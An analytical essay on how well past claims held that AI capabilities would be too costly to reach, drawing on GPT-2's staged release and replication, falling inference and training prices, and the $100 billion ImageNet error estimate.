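# The track record of claims that AI capabilities would cost too much to reach

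## What a cost-based argument claims and how to test one

Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems takes a great deal of computation, which costs money. People have often concluded that some capability, or a threat built on it, would stay too expensive for most groups. GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a simple example. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the price of the computation used to train it at no less than $4.6 million at cloud rates. A university laboratory with half a million dollars had good reason to think it could not train a model this good. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

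### The form of the argument

In a cost-based argument, someone concludes that group G will not have capability X because X costs C and G can spend only B, which is less than C. This is little more than arithmetic when applied to the present, but the conclusion is nearly always about the years ahead, while B and C are present figures. The argument also assumes that G has to pay C at all.

C can stand for two kinds of cost. Training cost is the one-time price of the computation that produces a model. The $4.6 million for GPT-3 is a training cost. It excludes salaries, research and failed runs, so it isn't comparable with another developer's total budget. Inference cost is the price of running the finished model, which users pay each time they use it. Both costs depend on compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps on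 decimal numbers. Some laws set a compute threshold, a legal trigger that applies once a model's training compute passes a stated number of FLOP. Anyone who expects such a threshold to catch every dangerous model is relying on a cost-based argument.

The most familiar way the argument fails is that C falls. Hardware gets cheaper, and between 2006 and 2021 the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, which means that reaching a given level of performance takes less compute. The compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Algorithmic gains therefore cut the cost by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware gains by a factor of 1.4, so together they should cut it by a factor of about 3.6. Actual costs fell at about that rate. Pilz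 and colleagues report that training an image classifier to this accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a factor of 3.8 a year.

Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gets part of what somebody else paid for. G can also avoid the training cost entirely by getting a copy of a model that already has X. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download and run the file of an open-weight model, and a thief can run a stolen one. G then pays only for inference. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the release of parameters as irreversible, since a developer cannot recall the copies.

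The budget figure may be wrong too. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. A forecaster who had fixed B at the 2023 figure would have been too low by a factor of about ninety. Sometimes C was also wrong from the start, because someone mistook the price of one way to reach X for the price of X itself. Heim and Pilz mention specialized models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts. These models could help in developing a bioweapon and may need little training compute, so the price of the largest general models is a poor guide to that danger.

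### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Developers usually publish what they charge for running a model but seldom publish their training costs, so the most detailed measurements of C are of inference prices.

In Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) over three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill, and each score represents a fixed level of capability. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 13 a year, or 47% a quarter. It fell faster in mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and more slowly in game-based puzzles, by a factor of 7 to 10. The time since a model first reached the score made a larger difference than the subject. Just after a score was first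 reached, its price was falling by a factor of 75 a year, and two years later by a factor of 4.7. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition and better technology drive the price down.

One of their examples contains a slip. They date o3, one of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, to January 31, 2025, and estimate that it could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. But on that January date OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 77% on the same exam at its highest effort setting (OpenAI, 2025). The full o3 followed on April 16 (OpenAI, 2025). The date and score both fit o3-mini, so the example is probably about that model. If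 the 30-cent estimate is for o3 after all, the same drop took about fifteen months, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, reached lower figures by a different method. The group, based at MIT, used archived web pages to recover the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes; companies charge by the million.) Multiplying these prices by the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark gave the price of sitting the whole test. For each benchmark they then fitted the equation

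log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time and the logit is a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the one of interest, because it gives the rate at which the price changes for models with the same score. The main results rest on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer with an eye on cost would choose among these.

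On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, the estimate was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are also compatible with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the decline as a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

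They also tried to separate technical progress from competition by looking only at open-weight models. Any hosting firm can offer these, so profit margins should be thin. The price of a given score on these models fell by a factor of just under 5 a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4, which leaves about 3 for algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include distillation and better training data. That figure covers only the models with the lowest price for their performance. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year.

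None of this made the best models cheaper to use. On the three benchmarks, the price of running the frontier model, meaning the one with the best performance to date, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues reconcile the two trends with a hypothetical example. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a 1% gain takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

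### Why the estimates disagree

In 2025 Epoch AI had found much steeper price declines. For each of six benchmarks, it took the cheapest model that scored at or above a given level and fitted a trend to the price per token. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or roughly tenfold a year. Prices for other levels of performance fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

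Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they can have a low price per token but a high price per answer. Epoch AI excluded these models for that reason, whereas Gundlach and colleagues included them and counted their tokens. The choice of unit probably explains little of the gap, because when Epoch AI recalculated six of its own trends per test instead of per token, the largest discrepancy was 200 times a year versus 400.

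Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that the older data caught an unusually fast early phase. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell faster after January 2024, by a median factor of 200 a year. The thinness of the older data is a more persuasive explanation. Epoch AI accepted trends with as few as four data points, and the MIT group had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The mix of score levels must matter as well, because a sample full of recently reached scores will show a steep average decline. In the MIT data, the price of the highest band of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year and that of the lowest band by only 1.7, in line with the slowdown that Roodman and Bye observed.

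The price of using a model can also differ from what it costs to run. Providers of one open-weight model, Llama-3.1-405B, charged from $0.90 to $9.50 per million tokens, with a median of about $3.50, according to *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, and that the curve would be much flatter if those losses were included.

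The Luna example gives this objection some support. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares models, listed Luna in early July 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut to both prices on July 30. That date is one day short of 18 months after January 31, 2025, which fits "just under 18 months", so the $0.0004 seems to reflect the new price. At the old price, the drop would have been about 145-fold instead of 725-fold. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), OpenAI credited software improvements with a 20% reduction in the cost of serving its models. The rest of the price cut may come from other savings or a thinner margin, and outsiders cannot tell which.

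How much the difference between price and cost matters depends on who G is. For ordinary customers, a subsidized price is as good as a low cost while the subsidy lasts. But a group that has to run the model on its own machines, perhaps because no company would knowingly accept it as a customer, pays the real cost.

All these studies also treat a benchmark score as the capability itself, which probably overstates what cheap models can do. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that inference costs will weigh on AI permanently, notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It adds that below a certain size a model may be too small for strong general abilities, however well it is distilled. Developers may also train on test questions by accident, or tune their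 models with a known benchmark in mind, which seems to have become more common since 2024. Partly for these reasons, the reply treats Epoch AI's own 2025 figures as weak evidence, and it settles on a very rough estimate that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That estimate still covers only the price of answering test questions. Real work also involves retries, checks and often a person who signs off on the result, and there is no reason to expect the cost of these to fall as quickly, so a claim about real use should assume a lower rate than the benchmark studies suggest.

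### Who gains when costs fall

It is tempting to picture falling costs as a gate that opens for latecomers while the leaders stand still. Pilz and colleagues show with a small model why this is wrong. Let i be the money that a developer invests in training compute, and p the performance of the resulting model. Hardware prices determine how much compute the money buys, f_h(i), and algorithmic efficiency determines what performance comes out of that compute, so that

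p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Over time, the investment needed to reach a fixed performance p falls, so more groups can reach a given capability (the access effect). The performance achievable with a fixed investment i also rises, so every group, including the richest, gets more for the same money (the performance effect).

If the model includes three developers with different budgets, the largest reaches a capability X first. A smaller company can afford X some time later, but by then the largest has moved on to Y. The prediction that the smaller company will not have X has then failed, although it is still true, and may stay true indefinitely, that the company will not have the best AI model available.

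The model assumes that all developers benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that their budgets stay constant. Neither assumption holds very well. The largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their advances to themselves, which widens their lead. A ceiling on performance narrows it. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a large budget brings hardly any advantage there. Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between the leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others. Governments and developers can use this time to prepare defenses, so its length matters even when nobody doubts that others will eventually be able to afford the capability.

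### From a rate to a date

If the cost of a fixed capability falls by the same factor r every year, it stands at C/rᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to the budget B and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r).

Suppose a capability costs $100 million and a group has $1 million. The group can afford the capability after ln(100)/ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years if the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, or after 2 years if it falls by a factor of 10 each year.

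Errors in C have a fairly small effect on the predicted date. Overestimating C tenfold makes the date 2.1 years too late if r is 3, and one year too late if r is 10. A growing budget shortens the wait. If B grows by a factor of g each year, r·g replaces r, and a group that doubles its budget annually waits 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

Choosing r is harder because it has to match the kind of cost in question. The ImageNet and GPT-3 examples imply that training a model to a fixed standard became 3 to 4 times cheaper each year, while a factor of 10 applies to inference prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude even for algorithmic efficiency alone. It pools four of them into a central rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. If hardware prices stayed constant, a hundredfold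 reduction would take five years at the central rate, eleven at the slowest and a little over two at the fastest.

The formula also treats r as constant, which Roodman and Bye's data contradict. Anyone who measures the decline in the first months after a breakthrough and extrapolates it will expect the newcomers sooner than they arrive. A hundredfold drop takes thirteen months if the price falls 75-fold a year, but three years if it falls 4.7-fold. For the frontier, the formula gives no date unless the budget grows faster than the price. If the price of the best performance triples every year, a group with a constant budget falls further behind.

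### Scoring a past claim

Much of the disagreement over old predictions arises because it is unclear exactly what they claimed. The first step is to establish whether a claim was about a fixed capability or the frontier. Falling costs will eventually disprove a claim that a fixed capability is too expensive, but the same claim about the frontier can remain true. The second step is to establish who was supposed to be unable to pay. If a single rich company pays, "nobody can afford this" is false, but "no criminal gang can afford this" may still be true. If the claim failed, the next step is to find out why. A price that fell on trend was foreseeable with the formula above, but a leaked file of weights was not. If the estimate of C was wrong, the barrier was never where people thought it was.

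The last step is to measure the time from the claim to the first documented case of a group that had X with a budget of no more than B. A prediction that fails after ten years may still have been adequate for a decision about the next five years. Some claims are never tested, because nobody with the smaller budget tried or because nobody reported the result, and these count as neither successes nor failures.

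The well-known cases are not a random sample of cost-based arguments, because failed predictions attract more attention than correct ones. When a student replicates a model or a start-up undercuts a giant, journalists dig out the old prediction. Someone who said in 2020 that a small college would not be training frontier models by 2025 was right, but nobody quotes them. The share of failures among the famous cases therefore doesn't show how often such arguments fail. The recorded delays between prediction and refutation are probably also skewed short, because a quick refutation makes a better story than a slow one. At least one bias makes failures look rarer than they are. Thieves and intelligence services do not announce what they have obtained, so some barriers that appear to have held may have failed without outsiders knowing.

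## GPT-2 and the cost of replicating a withheld model

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, but withheld the largest version because it was worried about malicious use. Critics thought this plan depended on other groups lacking the money and skill to train their own copy. Two master's students trained their own copy about six months later.

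### What OpenAI said and what critics heard

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and published only a version with 124 million parameters, 8% of the full model's 1,558 million. MIT Technology Review reported that August that OpenAI had switched in May from withholding the full model to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. OpenAI next released a version about a quarter of the full size, then one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model on November 5.

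OpenAI said it spaced out the releases to give itself and its research partners time to study the risks and benefits of one version before the next came out. In August, it expected to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

OpenAI did not claim that nobody else could afford to train such a model, but a delay would only gain time if others couldn't or wouldn't build the same thing in the meantime. Critics focused on this assumption. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the strategy relied on the models being difficult to replicate and requiring a lot of specialized knowledge. OpenAI itself later wrote that obscurity was not a valid release strategy because motivated actors could replicate the results anyway.

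### The Brown University replication

The two students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were at Brown University and had never worked on language modeling. In August 2019 they and two colleagues published OpenGPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that anyone could download.

The students could reuse other people's work for most of what they needed. They adapted the code of Grover, an earlier language model, and hardly changed its settings. With its small models, OpenAI had published the component that splits text into tokens. It had not released the training data, so the students rebuilt it from the description in OpenAI's paper. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes, then removed Wikipedia articles, near-duplicates and very short texts. The finished model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

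Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that the cloud compute for one training run was worth about $50,000, not counting the students' own work. Google provided the compute through a program for researchers, so the students did not pay for it. They also pointed out that slower hardware would have been considerably cheaper for anyone willing to wait.

The barrier fell in six months even though the cost had not fallen. The $50,000 is, if anything, slightly more than the usual estimate for GPT-2 itself. In the notation of the previous section, C had not changed and people had misjudged B. Two students don't have $50,000 to spend on an experiment, but they could get $50,000 worth of compute, and many companies, universities and governments could have paid for it. Even an accurate estimate of how fast costs were falling would not have helped to predict this. To predict in February 2019 how long the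 barrier would last, someone would have had to estimate how many groups could already get the hardware and how many of those were willing to publish the result.

Willingness to release a model made a difference in at least one case. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a model similar to GPT-2 and announced in June 2019 that he would release it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to, because he did not want to undermine a laboratory's attempt at caution. The Brown group considered the same question and decided in favor of release. They argued that many others could do what they had done, and that a public model would help defenders because large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

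By November the delay was no longer keeping much from anyone. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-2* (2019), the statement that accompanied the full model, that larger language models had come out since August. It had kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a complete test case of a staged release. The delay may still have been useful. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI found that the staged release and the research partnerships had helped it understand possible malicious uses. That is OpenAI's assessment of its own policy, but it is reasonable, because even a six-month delay leaves time for some research.

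### The price after 2019

OpenAI did not publish what GPT-2 cost to train. The usual figure comes from Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding employees, who has made a hobby of training equivalent models as cheaply as possible. In Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), he works from a 2019 Reddit thread and the model's description on a sharing site. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours, and each cost $8 an hour to rent:

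32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000.

Karpathy's own runs used a single machine with eight H100s, Nvidia chips released in 2022. The first run cost $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of his post. He then wrote nanochat, a small open-source program for training chatbots. Willison (2025) noted in *nanochat* that twelve hours of training with the program was enough to slightly outperform GPT-2. The price has since dropped below $50, according to the records in nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

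| Date | Training time | Price of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 29, 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 3, 2026 | 2.02 hours | about $48 |
| March 9, 2026 | 1.80 hours | about $43 |
| Mid-March 2026 | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

All the figures from October 2025 onward are based on a machine that costs $24 an hour. According to nanochat's project description, the two-hour run costs about $15 on spare capacity, which the provider can take back at any moment.

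The cost fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of about 590, or 2.5 a year. That is somewhat slower than the decline for GPT-3 or for image classifiers. The price fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year until July 2024, and by about 4.2 a year from then until January 2026. One likely reason for the faster decline is an open contest to train a small GPT-2-like model as fast as possible, which produced many of nanochat's improvements. Before the contest, few people had any reason to optimize an obsolete model.

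By the formula from the previous section, a hobbyist with $1,000 could replicate GPT-2 after ln(43)/ln(2.5) ≈ 4.1 years, in the spring of 2023. Karpathy's $672 run came more than a year later. By that standard, cost kept individuals out for about five years but did not stop an institution.

Karpathy credits the decline to better hardware, software, algorithms and data without saying how much each contributed, but a rough division is possible. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. If GPT-2 read 100 billion tokens, repeats included, as Karpathy believes, its training took about 9.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The January 2026 run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹, about 22 times less. Hardware explains another factor of 6. A TPU v3 delivered at most 420 trillion FLOP per second for $8 an hour, whereas an H100 delivers about 990 trillion, at the usual 16-bit precision, for $3. Together these make a factor of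 about 135. The remaining factor of 4 or so must come from software that keeps the chips busier.

The token count is the weak point of this calculation. If it is too high by a factor of three, the saving in compute shrinks to a factor of 7 and the gain from busier chips grows to a factor of 13. The hardware factor does not depend on the token count, and a factor of 6 over seven years is only 1.3 a year. Most of the fall in cost therefore came from what people learned about training.

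The effect of better data is harder to separate from that of better algorithms. Karpathy's 2024 run matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens. Part of that gain comes from better-filtered text and part from having more of it, since OpenAI had probably trained on its smaller collection about ten times over. Data also produced the largest single improvement among the later records. In March 2026 a new dataset from Nvidia helped cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, while a switch to 8-bit arithmetic a month earlier had saved 4%.

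None of these prices includes research. The March 9 record came from AI agents that Karpathy had set to improve the training code without supervision. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agents ran 700 experiments in two days. If they used one such machine the whole time, the search cost about $1,150, 27 times as much as the training run it improved. Anyone who downloads the code now gets the improvement without paying for the search.

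The same advances also raise the performance that a fixed budget can buy, which is the performance effect. In September 2026, *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) described a model that Vergnes had worked on in the evenings and then trained on rented chips. The model scores 0.384 on CORE, the test that Karpathy uses, against 0.257 for GPT-2.

### What the cheap runs reproduce

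That test, CORE, combines the results of 22 evaluations, and a nanochat run counts as a success if it beats GPT-2's score. The resulting model differs from GPT-2 in its architecture, training text and training method.

The score is also noisy. When Karpathy repeated the March 3 run seven times with identical settings, the results ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three scored below GPT-2. He accepted the record because the average was just high enough. The March 9 record is safer, with an average of 0.269 over five runs.

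A more serious problem is that CORE does not measure what worried OpenAI in 2019, which was GPT-2's ability to write long, coherent passages that people might mistake for human work. A model can do well on short test questions, especially after training on text chosen for its educational value, and still write worse than GPT-2. Nobody seems to have compared the cheap model's writing with GPT-2's. Karpathy likens a conversation with the cheap model to talking to a kindergartener, though GPT-2 was also poor at conversation. The $73 figure is good evidence that GPT-2's general level of ability has become very cheap to reach, but weaker evidence that persuasive writing has. This doubt matters little in practice, because the original GPT-2 has been free to download since November 2019.

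### Whether the feared misuse followed

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the smallest version had been public for almost nine months, the 774-million-parameter version for about two and a half months, and OpenGPT-2 for more than two. This is only somewhat reassuring, because nine months is a short time and the groups best able to misuse a language model are also the best at hiding it.

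Influence campaigns using AI-written text did appear later. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) described two that OpenAI had shut out of its service that October. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

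The comments most resemble what people feared in 2019, a flood of cheap machine-written text, and they achieved the least. The claims and articles that spread further had an institution, an apparent leak or a byline behind them. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. OpenAI can observe only its own service, so its reports would not include a campaign that ran an open-weight model on its own machines, and more careful operators may have escaped notice.

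Both groups used a commercial service far more capable than GPT-2 and did not have to train a model, so the price of training a GPT-2 equivalent did not limit them. The 2019 price of $43,000 would hardly have stopped them either, since anyone who can set up and staff a research center abroad can probably find that much. The later fall to $40 mattered mainly to students and hobbyists.

If a capability is cheap, many people will probably have it, but how much harm they do with it depends on what else the harm requires. In these campaigns, the text was probably the easy part. Operators still had to find an audience and give it a reason to believe them. GPT-2's history is a poor guide to what would happen if a model cheaply supplied the scarcest thing an attack requires.

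## The estimate that better image recognition would cost $100 billion

In October 2021, Thompson, Greenewald and two colleagues warned in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that progress in deep learning was becoming unaffordable. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, trains a network with millions or billions of adjustable parameters on examples. Their main case was image recognition. They estimated that training a model that mislabels only 5% of the photographs in a standard test would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Hardly anyone could pay that much for a single model, whereas many institutions could have paid for a copy of GPT-2 in 2019. The lead author, Neil Thompson of MIT, later co-wrote the MIT study of falling inference prices.

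### The ninth power

The $100 billion estimate is about top-1 error on ImageNet, a test in which a model learns from about 1.2 million photographs and then labels others it has not seen. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the model's first guess differs from the official label. The best model at the time of the calculation had a top-1 error of 11.5%. Top-5 error counts a miss only if all of the model's five best guesses are wrong. The 93% accuracy that cost $5 to reach in 2021 must be a top-5 figure, because the best top-1 accuracy a year later was 91%.

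The calculation comes from a paper that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, posted in July 2020. They began with theory. The compute needed for training grows with the number of parameters times the number of examples. Deep learning models usually have more parameters than examples (Noisy Student, the best ImageNet model of the time, had 480 million parameters), so the authors assumed that parameters must grow along with the data. Compute then grows with the square of n, the number of examples. Statistical theory adds that the error falls no faster than 1/√n. Dividing the error by k therefore takes at least k² times as much data, and

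compute ∝ n² ∝ (1/error)⁴.

By this bound, halving the error takes at least 16 times as much compute.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" reviewed 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and the recognition of names in text to find out how much compute better performance takes in practice. For ImageNet, it plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of compute and fitted a straight line with a slope of −0.11. Compute therefore grew with roughly the ninth power of performance (1/0.11 ≈ 9), so halving the error takes about 2⁹ = 512 times as much compute. For example, by 2018 NASNet-A had half the error of AlexNet, the model that made deep learning famous in 2012, but had used over 1,000 times as much compute. Better hardware accounted for a factor of six. The rest came from using more processors or running them longer,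 which raised the cost.

The fit is loose. Compute explained 43% of the variation in error, and the 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take between 128 and about 15,000 times as much compute. There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests, because few papers report their compute. When Thompson and colleagues revised the paper in 2022, they had 1,527 papers describing 785 models, but usable compute figures for only about 200 of them.

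### Which exponent leads to $100 billion

A table in the 2020 paper estimates, to the nearest power of ten, what training an image recognition model to a given error rate would require. For the 11.5% error rate already achieved, it gives 10²³ FLOP and a cost of about $1 million. Reaching 5% would take 10²⁸ FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit 10 billion pounds of carbon dioxide. Reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰, far more money than exists. These are the optimistic figures, because an exponential curve that fitted the data about equally well put the cost of 5% at $10¹⁹.

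Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% divides it by 2.3. With an exponent of 9, that takes 2.3⁹ ≈ 1,800 times as much compute, so a model that cost $1 million would cost $1.8 billion. But the table has compute rising by a factor of 100,000, which fits an exponent of 14 (2.3¹⁴ ≈ 116,000). The paper reports an exponent of about 14 for a second measure of compute, the number of processors times their speed times the training time. It describes this measure as less precise but available for more models. The magazine article mentions only the ninth power, yet its $100 billion figure is almost sixty times what the ninth power implies.

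The 2022 revision had more data, and the lowest error had by then fallen to 9.0%. It estimated that reaching 5% error would cost $1 billion. Its 567-fold increase in compute again fits the second measure.

| Fit | Starting error | Exponent | Extra compute for 5% error | Price, starting from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, operations | 11.5% | 9 | 1,800 times | $1.8 billion |
| 2020, processor time | 11.5% | 14 | 116,000 times | $116 billion |
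| 2022, operations | 9.0% | 12.1 | 1,200 times | $1.2 billion |
| 2022, processor time | 9.0% | 10.8 | 570 times | $570 million |

The estimates for other targets changed much more. In 2020, the estimated cost of reducing the error in object detection to 30% was $10¹⁵. Two years later it was $1 million, mainly because the fitted exponent had dropped from around 50 to 16.

The authors knew their predictions were imprecise, but argued in the magazine that this hardly mattered because the results were so extreme that the overall message would still hold. That defense would work if every plausible exponent led to an impossible cost. The exponent they emphasized leads to $1.8 billion, which is a lot for an image classifier but an amount a large technology company could easily afford.

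The writer Gwern made a different criticism in July 2020, in a comment under the Alignment Forum post *preprint the computational limits of deep learning*. Gwern was amazed that the paper collected scattered data points from the literature and ignored a series of controlled experiments in which researchers enlarge one type of model step by step and measure the effect. Such experiments hold the algorithm constant, so they isolate the effect of compute much better than a comparison of unrelated models.

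In the revised paper, Thompson and colleagues reply that good scaling within a family of models can simply mean that its small versions are bad. Within the NASNet family, compute grew as only the 5.3 power of performance. If that trend had continued, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have had an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record, but no such model appeared. EfficientNet, a family that stayed close to the best available performance at most sizes, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as that of the whole field. The reply is convincing about NASNet, and the EfficientNet comparison is the best evidence that the steep curve was real. However, the reply doesn't support the $100 billion estimate, which depended on an exponent that Thompson and colleagues had already lowered.

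### The price of a calculation

The $100 billion estimate used conversion rates from a 2019 University of Massachusetts Amherst study to turn compute into dollars and carbon. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) opened *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* with the $100 billion passage as an example of extrapolating from faulty estimates. Most of them worked at Google, so they had access to the real figures but also a stake in the answer.

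Their main example is the Evolved Transformer, a translation model that Google found with an automated search of possible designs. The Amherst researchers estimated that the search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Patterson and colleagues, the true figure was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. A factor of about 19 came from assuming that the search had used full-size models, when it had used a small practice task. The other factor of 5 came from assuming older chips and an average data center.

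Thompson and colleagues had cited this model as an extreme case that took more than two million hours on GPUs (the graphics chips on which most AI models train) and cost millions of dollars. Those figures were the inflated estimate for the search. Once the design was known, training a medium-sized version took 120 hours on Google's chips and cost about $40. The revised paper defends counting the search as part of the initial training cost. That is reasonable for Google, but anyone who uses the published design pays only $40.

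The factor of 88 does not apply to the $100 billion estimate. Most of it concerns how much computation one search needed, which the ImageNet estimate did not depend on. The table's figures imply about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At the rates in Karpathy's GPT-2 estimate, a dollar bought up to 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on Google's chips in 2019, so the conversion to dollars was about right for its time. Computation has since become cheaper, and an H100 at $3 an hour delivers up to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, the 2020 estimate would fall to roughly $8 billion and the 2022 estimate to roughly $80 million without any improvement in algorithms.

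The carbon estimate is weaker, because emissions also depend on where the electricity comes from. Patterson and colleagues calculated that a model matching a 2017 translation system could be trained in 2021 with 83 times less energy and 747 times less carbon. Much of the additional reduction in carbon comes from choosing a data center with cleaner power.

### What better algorithms could save

Thompson and colleagues allowed for algorithmic progress by adding the year of publication to their regression. They found that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, which is close to what others found.

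Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 5 every three years. The nine-month halving time for ImageNet comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which extended a dataset from Thompson's group. That rate is equivalent to a factor of 16 every three years, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval for the halving time of 4 to 25 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also attributed 44% of the improvement between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a much larger model from 2020, to better algorithms, 44% to more compute, and 12% to more data.

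These savings can't be applied directly to the ninth-power estimate, because it already includes some of them. Later models used both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope of a line drawn through all the models reflects both. In the 2022 data, the exponent rises from 12.1 to 15.5 when the year is held constant. The same regression implies that at constant compute the error falls by about 5% of its value each year. At that rate, it would take almost twelve years to go from 9.0% to 5%. If hardware also improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, a constant budget would be enough to reach 5% in about eight years, around 2030. The paper's own regression therefore implied that 5% would eventually be affordable, provided that both trends continued.

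They doubted that the algorithmic trend would continue for the best performance, and wrote that the savings in compute might apply mostly to lower levels. Hernandez and Brown had indeed measured how much less compute people needed to match a seven-year-old model. Erdil and Besiroglu give some reason to think otherwise. They found that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold with the chosen level of accuracy, and that harder levels showed faster progress, since an old method may need almost unlimited compute to match a recent one. But such studies cover only levels that somebody has already reached, so they can't settle how much compute the first model to reach a new level will need.

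For the same reason, the $5 classifier does not refute Thompson and colleagues, who warned about the cost of advancing the frontier rather than the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability.

### ImageNet after the forecast

A chart in the magazine article extrapolated the recent trend in error rates to 5% in 2025. The authors presented this as what the trend might suggest, and they did not expect anyone to pay to reach that rate.

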